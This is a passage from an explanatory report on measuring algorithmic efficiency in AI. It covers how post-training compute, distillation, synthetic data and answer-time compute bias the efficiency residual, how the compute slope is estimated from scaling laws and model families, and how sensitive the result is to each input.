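The size of the shift remains unknown. Anson Ho writes in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter from Epoch AI, that there is too little public data on post-training compute to establish a growth trend. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had shared details of its methods or compute.

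An analyst can still calculate the error that different post-training shares would cause. If the share started at 2 percent, a rise to 10 percent would inflate estimated efficiency growth over the period by a factor of 1.09, a rise to 25 percent by 1.31, and a rise to 75 percent by 3.9. The correction is small until post-training approaches the size of pretraining, and then it grows quickly.

### Teacher models and synthetic data

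Developers can also train a model on the output of another model. In distillation, a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of Google's language model BERT with 3 percent of BERT's training compute. If BERT took 100 units of compute, counting only the student's 3 units makes efficiency appear to rise 33-fold. Counting the teacher as well gives 103 units for slightly less capability, so the gain disappears.

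Neither count is quite fair when one teacher serves many students. If we split BERT's training input equally among ten students, each student's total is 10 + 3 = 13 units, and the apparent gain is about eightfold. The equal split is arbitrary, since there is no market price for the teacher's contribution to each student.

European regulators count all the FLOP used to create a teacher model toward the total for a model distilled from it, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models exceed 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission's guidelines count all computation that contributes directly to updating a model's parameters. That includes generating synthetic data, meaning training data produced by AI models, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports. Counting the teacher's compute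 makes sense for a regulator who wants to prevent a developer from escaping the rules by distilling a large model. In a growth account that covers several students of one teacher, it would count the teacher's compute several times.

Synthetic data may matter more than distillation at the frontier, where there is often no larger model to distill from. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, compared with about six for training on one. Suppose a model with 400 billion active parameters generates 1 trillion of the 10 trillion tokens for the training run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP described above. Generating them takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP, or 13 percent of the compute used in the run. If the developer keeps only a tenth of what the model generates, producing the same 1 trillion tokens takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the training run itself.

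These numbers are illustrative, and developers don't publish the real ones. Synthetic data has become much more common since the early 2020s, so leaving it out very probably inflates the residual. In their work on the capability index, Ho and colleagues avoided part of the problem by dropping distilled models before they estimated algorithmic progress, citing the additional compute behind distillation and large-scale synthetic data. The remaining models may still have learned from smaller amounts of synthetic text.

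### Compute used when the model answers

A reasoning model writes long intermediate steps before it answers, and it usually scores higher when it can write more of them. This computation happens after training, so it is not part of T. In an account based on training compute alone, the resulting gain in C appears as algorithmic efficiency.

Adding it to T would not work, because a developer trains a model once but pays for answers every time someone asks a question. One solution is to compare models at the same answer length. The other is to give answer-time compute, I, its own term:

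C = k × ln(A × T) + m × ln(I) + constant

Leaving out compute per answer (I) then inflates the residual by (m / k) × gI. With illustrative slopes of k = 6 and m = 2, an eightfold increase in compute per answer looks like a doubling of algorithmic efficiency, since 8^(1/3) = 2.

The capability index already mixes different amounts of answer-time compute. Its entries include Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 64,000 reasoning tokens, Claude Opus 4 with 16,000, and earlier models that did no extended reasoning. Public figures on growth in compute per answer are too patchy to estimate gI for the frontier, but the move to reasoning models from late 2024 raised it sharply, so the bias is upward.

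Ho's newsletter estimates that early reasoning models achieved roughly a tenfold gain in training efficiency on benchmarks such as GPQA and MATH, a set of competition problems. Because the comparison measures only training compute, the tenfold figure includes any benefit from longer answers. Part of the gain still comes from better training, since older models made poor use of long reasoning and developers had to find training methods that taught newer models to benefit from it.

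### Millidge's argument about data

Purchased data and expert labelling are the largest inputs outside compute. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters should divide AI progress into compute, algorithms and data, because much of what they call algorithmic progress comes from better data. He says his argument rests on experience in the field rather than detailed evidence.

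Millidge finds few important algorithmic changes in the preceding three years. The main one is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, and it too depends on having suitable tasks. Most of the others, such as better load balancing in mixture-of-experts models, had small effects. Over the same years, developers moved from training on largely unfiltered web pages to using synthetic and expert-written material aimed at the skills that benchmarks test. Millidge considers the architecture and training setup of Alibaba's Qwen3 practically identical to those of Meta's older Llama 2, and he attributes Qwen3's far better performance almost entirely to its data.

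He also points to spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply AI developers with labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion. Developers also pay doctors and other specialists to write questions and example answers, and buy simulated websites and computer desktops for training models. By early 2026, Ho put data-related spending at OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions of dollars. No public series tracks how fast it is growing. Millidge thinks data spending could plausibly be growing three- to fourfold a year, as compute spending is, but says he lacks the data to claim this.

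If that guess is right, spending alone is not enough to support his argument. Data would remain a constant share of the budget, so by the omitted-input rule, adding it to total spending would not change how fast the total grows. Data can explain the residual only through a separate effect on capability, the δ × gD term above, and we cannot determine δ from spending figures.

The Qwen3 comparison is also confounded by dataset size. Millidge notes that Qwen3's datasets are bigger as well as better targeted. More tokens mean more training compute at a given model size, so T already accounts for part of the improvement.

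*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) is a weaker objection than it might seem. It attributes 72 percent of measured efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the switch from an older architecture to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. But most of that switch took place before the years Millidge discusses. The paper also measures prediction error, which need not fall when a developer adds material suited to benchmark questions. Fogelson, a co-author, has said that the team does not claim that data must fill the gap their experiments leave, or that data explains improvements in capability more broadly.

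To separate the effects of data and methods, Millidge proposed training models with old and new methods on old and new data, using the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, did this on a small scale. The team combined model recipes from GPT-2 (2019) to OLMo-2 (2025) with public datasets from the same years, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

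Multiplying the two gains would give a 44-fold improvement, but the team measured the combined improvement at 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. If both separate gains start from the 2019 combination, data's share of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale is 92 percent when data is credited first and 52 percent when recipes are credited first.

The team gives reasons to doubt that the result applies to frontier models. Small models have little capacity to spare for bad text, so they benefit more from careful filtering. Some recipe changes help only in larger runs, or make those runs possible by preventing them from failing. The datasets were mostly selections from the same collection of web pages. The experiment therefore supports Millidge's view that data is important in pretraining, but it did not test the expert-written and synthetic material central to his argument.

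Another small-scale comparison gives a similar result, but on weaker evidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) considers nanochat, a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks at one six-hundredth of the training cost. The essay splits the saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for running those algorithms more efficiently on the chips, and 8 for data. These multiply to exactly 600, but the factor for data is a guess.

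Ho thinks better data might account for most of the measured efficiency gains, and considers synthetic data and distillation the strongest point in Millidge's argument. He is not yet convinced that their effects are large enough, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. He concludes that better data is important, as are algorithmic changes whose benefits grow with training scale. Data probably accounts for a large part of the residual, but existing experiments cannot establish whether its share at the frontier is nearer a third or three-quarters.

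### Whether better data is an input or productivity

An analyst can leave better data inside A or count it as an input. Ho's newsletter leaves it inside A, as part of software progress. One version of Cunningham and colleagues' model counts data as an input that contributes to capability separately from algorithmic efficiency. The total is the same either way. In the illustrative year below, data spending grows 3.5-fold (1.25 on a logarithmic scale) and δ is 0.2, so data contributes 0.25.

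| Contribution to yearly growth, in log units of compute | Data inside A | Data as an input |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Data | – | 0.25 |
| Efficiency residual | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Total | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Jorgenson and Griliches made a comparable choice when they weighted hours of work by workers' schooling, which attributed to labour some of the growth previously counted as productivity. The analyst also has to adjust spending for wages before using it to measure D, because if specialists' hourly pay doubles, spending rises without producing more data.

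Whether to count data as an input depends on the question. Someone asking how long progress can continue on a limited budget may prefer to count it, since developers have to pay for new expert answers each time they teach a new skill. Someone comparing how much capability two companies get from the same compute can leave data in A. A mixed rule could count purchased answers as an input but leave filtering methods in A, since a method, like any other discovery, costs little to reuse.

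The measure of research effort, R, has to be consistent with this choice. If A includes better data, R has to include the work of the people who create and select that data. If data is an input to the model, their work belongs in D and should not also be counted in R. Likewise, an analyst who counts the compute used to generate synthetic data in T should not also treat the resulting text as an improvement in data quality that required no input.

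### Errors that shrink the residual

Omitted inputs have mostly pushed the residual up in recent years, but overstating the growth of compute pushes it down. If the compute estimate for the last model in a two-year account is three times too high, yearly efficiency growth comes out too low by a factor of about 1.7. If the estimates for the first and last models are both off threefold in the same direction, the errors cancel out.

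Inferring compute from benchmark scores tends to cause such errors. The method assumes that a new model turns compute into performance about as efficiently as the reference models. A more efficient model therefore appears to have used more compute than it did, which hides the progress the account should measure. Epoch AI declined to estimate the compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from its scores for this reason.

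The hardware method overstates compute when actual utilisation is lower than the analyst assumes. If the analyst assumes 40 percent throughout, but utilisation falls to 30 percent as a developer connects more chips, the compute estimate for the last model is a third too high, and the analyst understates efficiency growth by the same factor. However, Epoch AI found utilisation figures for only 22 models, and these show a slight upward trend. If that trend holds more widely, assuming constant utilisation slightly understates compute growth and so overstates efficiency growth.

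Gains in utilisation can also be counted twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical company whose utilisation falls from 60 to 40 percent when it buys more chips, and whose engineers then restore it to 60. The company could call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic improvement. But T measures the operations the chips actually perform, so it already includes this gain, and adding the gain to A would count it again.

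Epoch AI counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Newer chips can do more operations per second at lower precision, and if each of these contributes less to training, raw FLOP overstates the growth of useful compute. Calculating compute from total instead of active parameters also overstates growth as mixture-of-experts models become sparser. The comment on *My picture of the present in AI* puts the active share at about one in eight for GPT-4 and one in thirty for Kimi K2, a more recent model from Moonshot AI. On those figures, using total parameters for both models would overstate compute growth nearly fourfold.

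Finally, some omitted inputs grow more slowly than compute. Kim, Kotha and colleagues note in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* that compute is growing much faster than the supply of web text. They found that when the amount of text is fixed, the usual ways of spending more compute, repeating the text or enlarging the model, eventually lead to overfitting, where the model fits its training text too closely and gets worse at predicting new text. Stronger regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data, made additional compute useful again. Older models generally received more fresh text with each increase in compute. If an analyst estimates the compute slope k from those models and applies it to newer ones that are short of text, k will be too high and the efficiency residual too low.

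## Estimating how much capability extra compute buys

Besides the capability index and training compute, the capability account needs the compute slope k, the number of index points gained per natural-log unit of compute. Estimates of k can come from scaling laws, from families of models that one developer trained with the same methods, or from regressions across many unrelated models. The estimates differ by more than a factor of two across these sources.

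### The exponent in the Chinchilla scaling law

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the final losses with this formula:

L = E + a / N^α + b / D^β

L is pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. (D, α and β meant different things in the earlier formulas for benchmarks and data quality.) E is the irreducible loss, which no model can get below. The other two terms are the losses from having a finite model and a finite amount of text. Their sum, L − E, is the reducible loss. The law is named after Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that the team trained to test its conclusions.

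To find how loss depends on compute, suppose a developer has a budget of T operations and must choose N and D so that 6 × N × D = T. Making the model 1 percent larger then means using 1 percent less text. The larger model shrinks the size term by α percent, and the smaller dataset raises the data term by β percent. At the best choice these two effects cancel:

α × a / N^α = β × b / D^β

The two terms must therefore stay in a fixed ratio as the budget grows, so they fall at the same rate. With gN and gD as the logarithmic growth rates of N and D, this means that α × gN = β × gD. The budget also requires gN + gD = gT. Solving the two equations gives gN = gT × β / (α + β), and the size term falls at the rate α × gN. Hence

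L − E = constant × T^(−γ), where γ = αβ / (α + β)

The published values, rounded to α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, give γ = 0.0952 / 0.62 = 0.154. Halving reducible loss then takes 2^(1/γ) times the compute, or about 91 times. The unrounded values, 0.3392 and 0.2849, give γ = 0.155 and a factor of 88.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the original fit was wrong for a more serious reason than rounding. The paper reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and refitted the formula, obtaining α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The exponent is then 0.1272 / 0.7136 = 0.178, and halving reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute. The original team later confirmed that its fitting software had stopped too early. The original fit also implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, while the new fit implies about 20. This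 is a good reason to prefer the new fit, because Chinchilla itself used 20 and the original team's other two methods supported that ratio.

The new exponents have standard errors of about 0.02 each. If those errors are independent, γ has a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.164 to 0.192, so halving reducible loss takes 37 to 68 times as much compute.

A larger exponent does not necessarily mean that extra compute adds more capability. The next table shows both fits at Chinchilla's compute budget, about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, with the best split between parameters and tokens under each fit.

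| | Original fit, unrounded | 2024 re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Exponent, γ | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Compute needed to halve reducible loss | 88 times | 49 times |
| Reducible loss at Chinchilla's budget | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Fall in loss from doubling that budget | 0.023 | 0.018 |

The re-estimate has a higher exponent but gives a smaller gain from doubling compute, because its irreducible loss, E, is also higher, leaving less loss for extra compute to remove. Comparing exponents from two studies therefore requires comparing their values of E too.

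Scaling-law fits are also sensitive to choices that look minor. In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) trained 22 models of up to 2 billion parameters and fitted laws to different selections of saved checkpoints. With one fitting method, the exponent relating the best model size to compute was 0.46 on all the checkpoints and 0.80 on those saved after 120 billion tokens of training. That exponent is β / (α + β), and multiplying it by α gives γ. A new selection would also change α, so the instability does not carry over fully to γ, but it is still a reason not to trust any single fit.

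*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the advice on how to divide compute between parameters and tokens is robust. Growth accounting also has to predict how much loss falls when compute grows many times over, which is harder. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula describes the original runs well but predicts larger runs less accurately the further they lie beyond the runs used to fit it. That distance can be large in practice, since only 13 of the 51 scaling papers surveyed in *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters.

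### Why the exponent is not yet a compute slope

The exponent γ is an elasticity of reducible loss, not total loss. In the re-estimated fit, one percent more compute lowers reducible loss by 0.178 percent. At Chinchilla's budget, reducible loss is only 0.16 of a total loss of 1.97, so the same increase in compute lowers total loss by about 0.014 percent. Raising compute 49-fold halves reducible loss and lowers total loss by 4 percent. The percentage fall in either loss doesn't measure how much more the model can do, because a small fall in loss can accompany a large gain on benchmarks.

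To get from loss to the capability index, an analyst needs a second relationship. The simplest assumption is that the index rises by h points whenever reducible loss falls by one natural-log unit. Then

k = h × γ

Estimating h requires models with both a comparable published loss and enough benchmark results for an index score, which rules out most frontier models. The result also depends on an uncertain estimate of E, which determines how much of the loss counts as reducible.

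The assumption could be wrong. If the index instead rose in proportion to the fall in loss, each doubling of compute would add about 12 percent fewer points than the one before, and k would shrink as models grew. Within the range they observe, Ho and colleagues find that the index rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, which favours the original assumption. Li and colleagues caution that a scaling study's conclusions can change completely with the choice of performance metric. For these reasons, k cannot be estimated from the scaling law alone.

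### Families that share a training recipe

A model family is a set of models of different sizes that a developer trains with the same algorithms and data, so differences in capability within the family should come mainly from compute. An analyst can estimate k by plotting each model's index score against the natural logarithm of its training compute and taking the slope of the fitted line. This method measures capability directly, so it needs neither γ nor h.

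Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate slopes for three families of Meta's language models, with four models in each. The slopes are in units of the original index, which is anchored to WinoGrande.

| Family | Slope k, original index units per natural-log unit of compute |
|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 |
| Average, before rounding | 0.168 |

The differences in the slope k matter because effective compute depends exponentially on 1/k. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart on this scale. With LLaMA 2's slope, that gap equals a 190-fold increase in effective compute, since e^(1.05/0.20) ≈ 190. With LLaMA 3.1's slope, it equals about a 6,300-fold increase.

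Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 value but could not explain it. As far as they knew, Meta had not distilled the smaller models in that family, so they had no strong reason to exclude it. Any training data or method that helps small models more than large ones would flatten the slope. Synthetic text written by the largest model could do this, because the compute used to generate it would not be counted in the smaller models' compute. When Ho and colleagues included distilled models, they could add Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, which had a slope of 0.15. The average barely changed, to 0.1625.

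Much of the spread could also be noise. Suppose four models are evenly spaced over a tenfold range of compute, and each index score has a typical error of 0.05 units, or about a month of progress at the frontier. The standard error is then about 0.03 for each slope and about 0.04 for the difference between two slopes. A gap of 0.08 between LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 would not be very surprising even if their true slopes were equal. If we treat the three families as a random sample, the 95 percent interval for the average slope runs from 0.06 to 0.27.

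A larger set of model families suggests that slopes do differ. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, built a general capability score from eight benchmarks. In each of the 12 families they plotted, the score rose almost linearly with log compute (R² of at least 0.94). The slopes ranged from 0.13 per tenfold increase in compute for Meta's older OPT models to 0.58 for CodeLlama, Meta's programming models. Llama had a slope of 0.38 and Llama 2 had 0.52.

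These numbers are on a different scale from Ho and colleagues' index, so only their ratios are comparable. Llama 2's slope is 37 percent higher than Llama's on Ruan and colleagues' score, but only 11 percent higher on the index. Part of the larger variation probably arises because the score is a weighted sum of benchmark results, without the S-shaped curve that the capability index uses to correct for very hard and very easy tests. Weak models that guess on most questions gain little from additional compute until they start to solve some of them, which would explain the shallow slopes of OPT and other early families. Even so, a straight line within every family does not imply that all families share one k.

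Models in a family that shares a training recipe also may not use compute optimally. If a developer trains every size on the same text, all the additional compute goes into parameters. By the re-estimated Chinchilla formula, with 1.4 trillion tokens throughout, reducible loss falls with compute at an exponent of 0.21 between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The exponent drops to 0.15 between 70 and 700 billion, because the fixed amount of text limits larger models more. The compute-optimal exponent, which requires increasing both parameters and text, is 0.178 in both ranges, so a family's slope can be steeper or shallower than the optimal one.

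### Regressions across many models

Newer models tend to use both more compute and better methods. A regression on compute alone will therefore attribute gains from better methods to compute if it includes every model with a known index score and compute estimate to make up for the shortage of families.

The year 1 example from the first section shows how large this error can be. Its slope is k = 6, and training compute and algorithmic efficiency grow by 1.4 and 0.6 natural-log units a year, so the index rises by 12 points. If every model in the dataset lies exactly on this trend, a regression of the index on log compute gives a slope of 12 / 1.4 = 8.6 instead of 6. Using 8.6 in the capability account gives an efficiency residual of 12 / 8.6 − 1.4 = 0, which attributes all of the growth to compute even though algorithms contributed 30 percent of it.

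In general, leaving out the release date changes the slope as follows:

estimated slope = k + (yearly gain at fixed compute) × (additional years of release date per log unit of compute)

Both terms in the product are normally positive, so the bias is upward. It is smaller in a dataset with many recent small models, because compute is then less correlated with date. Ho and colleagues estimated a slope of 0.22 (95 percent interval 0.19 to 0.24) from all their models with compute estimates. They warned of this bias, and the slope is indeed higher than their family average of 0.168.

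Adding the release date to the regression lets its coefficient capture better methods, so that the slope on compute captures compute alone. This removes the bias if methods improve steadily over time, but compute and release date are so correlated that the data contain little information for estimating either effect, a problem economists call collinearity. If the correlation is r, the standard error of the compute slope is 1 / √(1 − r²) times what it would be without the correlation. That factor is 2.3 when r is 0.9 and 5 when r is 0.98.

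Ho and colleagues also tried this version. They estimated that models with the same compute improved by 0.37 index units a year, equivalent to a 20-fold fall in the compute needed for a given capability. The implied slope is 0.37 / ln 20 = 0.12. Adding one variable reduced the slope by almost half. Ho and colleagues treated the result as a check on their main estimate because compute and date are correlated.

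Researchers can separate the two effects only by studying models that depart from the usual pattern. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Such pairs are informative but easy to misread. A month of general progress cannot explain a fivefold reduction in compute, so it must reflect differences in the two companies' methods or in inputs not counted as training compute.

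Random errors in the compute estimates flatten the slope, because the regression treats a model whose compute was underestimated as one that used little compute. Suppose true log compute has a standard deviation of 2.5 across models, and every estimate is as uncertain as those Epoch AI labels "likely", which can be off by a factor of 10 in either direction. The estimated slope would then be about 24 percent too low. This error can partly hide the upward bias from leaving out the date. It hardly affects model families whose developers publish parameter and token counts.

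### The estimate of 6.5 index points

Cunningham and colleagues use a much steeper slope, roughly 6.5 points on the published Epoch Capabilities Index per natural-log unit of compute. The family average of 0.168 is on the original scale, so we have to convert it to compare the two. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart on the original scale and about 24 points apart on the published index, so one unit equals about 23 points. The family average is therefore about 3.9 points per natural-log unit of compute.

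| Estimate | Original units | Published points |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 family | 0.12 | 2.8 |
| Many models, with release date | 0.12 | 2.8 |
| Average of three families | 0.168 | 3.9 |
| LLaMA 2 family | 0.20 | 4.6 |
| Many models, without release date | 0.22 | 5.1 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 0.28 | 6.5 |

All the estimates except the last come from Ho and colleagues.

Cunningham and colleagues describe their figure of 6.5 as the slope from regressing the index on log compute across models, using Epoch AI's data. They mention no control for release date or model family, so the figure appears to include some of the effect of better algorithms. Its position at the top of the table is consistent with this.

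Bias from omitting the date may not explain the whole difference, because 6.5 is also above the 95 percent interval for Ho and colleagues' slope without dates, which is about 4.4 to 5.5 points. A dataset with more frontier models would have a stronger correlation between compute and date, and so a larger bias. The two groups may also have used different editions of the index, and a fixed conversion rate can't correct for changes in how models score relative to one another.

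The conversion rate is also uncertain, but not by enough to explain the gap between 3.9 and 6.5. It depends on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet anchors the published index at 130. If it is the June 2024 version, one original unit equals 23.8 points and the family average becomes 4.0. The October 2024 version would make a unit equal 29 points and raise the average to 4.9, but it would also put GPT-4 and GPT-5 about 31 points apart instead of 24. A unit would have to equal 39 points for 0.168 to convert to 6.5.

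The logarithm's base can also cause confusion. A slope of 6.5 per tenfold increase in compute would be 2.8 per natural-log unit. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the index and use their figure as an elasticity, so the slope must be per natural-log unit.

The choice of slope affects their main result. They ask when AI's contribution to research would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. With a return to research of 1 and a slope of 6.5, they calculate that each additional index point must raise research effort by at least 1 / 6.5, or 15 percent. With a slope of 3.9, the threshold is 26 percent. They roughly estimate the actual effect since early 2025 at 9 percent, which is below both thresholds but much further below the second.

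### Choosing a slope and a range

An analyst who wants to estimate k for a growth account can proceed as follows.

1. Take all index scores from one edition, and use natural logarithms throughout. A slope per tenfold increase in compute has to be divided by 2.3.
2. Find families whose developers published the number of parameters and tokens for every size. Leave out distilled models, and exclude any model whose compute someone inferred from its benchmark scores.
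3. Plot each family separately. If the points bend, one slope will not fit the whole range, which matters when better algorithms pay off mainly in large training runs.
4. Average the family slopes for a central value, and keep the lowest and highest for the range.
5. Run a regression across many models with and without release dates. If the compute estimates are accurate, the slope without dates is likely to be too high and can serve as an upper limit.

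Given the evidence above, a reasonable central value is 3.9 published points per natural-log unit of compute, with a range of 2.8 to 5.1. The LLaMA 3.1 family and the regression with dates both support the lower end, and the upper end is Ho and colleagues' slope without dates. This range is a judgement, not a confidence interval. The interval based on the three families alone is wider, at about 1.5 to 6.2 points. An analyst can also try 6.5 to test the case where compute matters more than the family evidence suggests, but should not use it as the central value unless a regression that accounts for release dates supports it.

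The estimates are least certain for the newest models. The three LLaMA families date from 2023 and 2024, before reinforcement learning took up a large share of training compute at the frontier. Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether an extra operation used for it raises the index by more or less than one used for pretraining. A developer could find out by training models of four or five sizes with its current recipe, over at least a hundredfold range of compute, and running the same benchmarks on each. With index errors of 0.05 units, four models spanning a hundredfold range would give a slope with a standard error of about 0.015, half that from a tenfold range.

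## Computing the efficiency residual and testing its sensitivity

The capability account needs three inputs: the yearly rise in the index, the compute slope and the growth of training compute. If gC stands for the index units gained in a year, the efficiency residual is

gA = gC / k − gT

Ho and colleagues measured the first two inputs. Frontier models gained 0.55 units a year on the original index (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67), and the slope averaged 0.168 across the three LLaMA families. Their results also imply a rate of compute growth, which they do not state. They estimate that better methods alone would have raised the frontier by 0.297 units a year at fixed training compute, which leaves 0.253 units for compute. Dividing 0.253 by the slope gives 1.51 on a natural-log scale, or growth of about 4.5-fold a year.

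This rate is approximate because the 0.55 describes all frontier models, while the 0.297 comes from non-distilled models with compute estimates. The same subtraction with single-family results gives 3.5-fold to 4.3-fold. Published trends are similar or slightly higher. Using data up to May 2024, Epoch AI found growth of 4.2-fold a year for frontier models of all kinds after 2018, and 5.0-fold for the largest language models after mid-2020. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, which has later data, also gives 5-fold for frontier language models since 2020.

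### The calculation

With the average slope, a rise of 0.55 index units corresponds to 0.55 / 0.168 = 3.27 log units of effective compute, or 26-fold growth in a year. Subtracting gT = ln 4.5 = 1.50 for training compute leaves gA = 1.77, so algorithmic efficiency grew e^1.77 = 5.9-fold a year. Training compute accounts for k × gT / gC = 46 percent of the capability growth.

The next table repeats the calculation with the lowest and highest family slopes. The index growth and the slopes are measured, while the 4.5-fold compute growth is implied.

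| Slope k | gC / k | gA | Efficiency growth a year | Compute's share of capability growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (LLaMA 3.1) | 4.58 | 3.08 | 22-fold | 33% |
| 0.168 (average) | 3.27 | 1.77 | 5.9-fold | 46% |
| 0.20 (LLaMA 2) | 2.75 | 1.25 | 3.5-fold | 55% |

The middle row has to match Ho and colleagues' central estimate of about 6-fold because the compute growth rate comes from that estimate. The other rows are a partial check. Ho and colleagues report 4-fold for LLaMA 2, with a 95 percent interval of 1 to 10, and 20-fold for LLaMA 3.1, with an interval of 7 to 50. Their overall range runs from 1-fold, which means no efficiency improvement, to 50-fold, and covers both the differences between families and the uncertainty within each one.

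They also tried other methods on the same index.

| Method | Efficiency growth a year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Average family slope, most capable models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Average family slope, most efficient models | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| One slope from all models with compute estimates, most capable models | 2.7-fold | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Regression on compute and release date | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
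| Direct comparison of similar models | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |

The second row follows the models that did best for the compute they used, even if a larger model scored higher. The third row has the narrowest range of the five, but that is no reason to prefer it. It uses the slope estimated without release dates, which is probably too high.

The direct comparison does not need a slope. Ho and colleagues divided the index into overlapping bands 0.3 units wide. For each band, they selected the first model to reach it and each later model that did so with less compute than any before it, then fitted a line to the compute these models used over time. Across the ten bands, the compute requirement fell 300-fold a year in one and 400-fold in another, but 5-fold or less in four. Each line depends on a few models, and the team considers this method less reliable than the family slopes.

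### Why the slope matters so much

Small differences in the slope k have large effects because gC is divided by k and the result is then exponentiated. Lowering k from 0.20 to 0.12 raises gC / k from 2.75 to 4.58. Since gT is the same in both cases, gA also rises by 1.83, which increases the corresponding yearly multiple by a factor of e^1.83, or 6.2.

The derivative shows how the sensitivity depends on the slope itself:

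∂gA / ∂k = −gC / k²

At k = 0.168 the derivative is −19.5, and raising the slope by 0.01 lowers efficiency growth from 5.9-fold to 4.9-fold a year. At k = 0.12 the derivative is −38.2, about twice as large, and the same change lowers the estimate from 22-fold to 15-fold. Underestimating k therefore distorts the estimate more than overestimating it by the same amount. The 95 percent interval for the average slope from three families, 0.06 to 0.27, implies efficiency growth of between 1.7-fold and more than 2,000-fold a year. The upper figure is implausible, but data from the three families alone cannot exclude it.

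The residual also depends on the order of averaging. Averaging the three family slopes and then computing the residual gives 5.9-fold. Computing gA for each family first and averaging the three values gives 7.1-fold, and averaging the three yearly multiples gives 10-fold. All three procedures weight the families equally. The last is the hardest to defend because the LLaMA 3.1 result dominates it, and Ho and colleagues trust that family least.

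### Ranking the three inputs

The other two derivatives are ∂gA / ∂gC = 1/k and ∂gA / ∂gT = −1. To compare the inputs fairly, we can ask what a one percent error in each does to the yearly efficiency multiple. At the central values:

- a slope that is one percent too high makes the multiple about 3.3 percent too low;
- capability growth that is one percent too high makes it about 3.3 percent too high;
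- a compute growth rate, gT, that is one percent too high makes it about 1.5 percent too low.

The first two effects are equal in size because the formula uses only the ratio gC / k.

The ranking also depends on how uncertain each input is. The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values. The slope range is the one recommended in the previous section, converted back to original units. The capability range is the 95 percent interval above, and the compute range is the 90 percent interval that Epoch AI gives for language models since 2020.

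| Input varied | Range | Efficiency growth a year | Ratio of highest to lowest | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope, k | 0.12 to 0.22 | 22-fold to 2.7-fold | 8.0 | 33% to 60% |
| Capability growth, gC | 0.45 to 0.67 | 3.2-fold to 12-fold | 3.7 | 56% to 38% |
| Compute growth | 4-fold to 6-fold | 6.6-fold to 4.4-fold | 1.5 | 42% to 55% |

If the errors are independent and we treat the ranges as comparable, the slope accounts for roughly 70 percent of the variance in gA, capability growth for 28 percent and compute growth for 3 percent. Better estimates of training compute would therefore do little to reduce the uncertainty in a long-run account unless they also improved the estimate of the slope.

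Over short periods the ranking can change. Epoch AI estimated that compute growth among notable models was 4.4-fold a year from February 2022 to May 2024, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 11.8. Moving across that interval changes the efficiency estimate by a factor of 7.9, almost as much as the slope does, so both matter when studying a single year of progress.

### Estimates from other data

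Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used the same rearranged equation with the logarithm of METR's time horizon instead of the index. Using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, they estimated a slope of about 0.454 log units of horizon per log unit of compute. The residual was 1.27 log units a year, or 3.5-fold, with a 95 percent interval of 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

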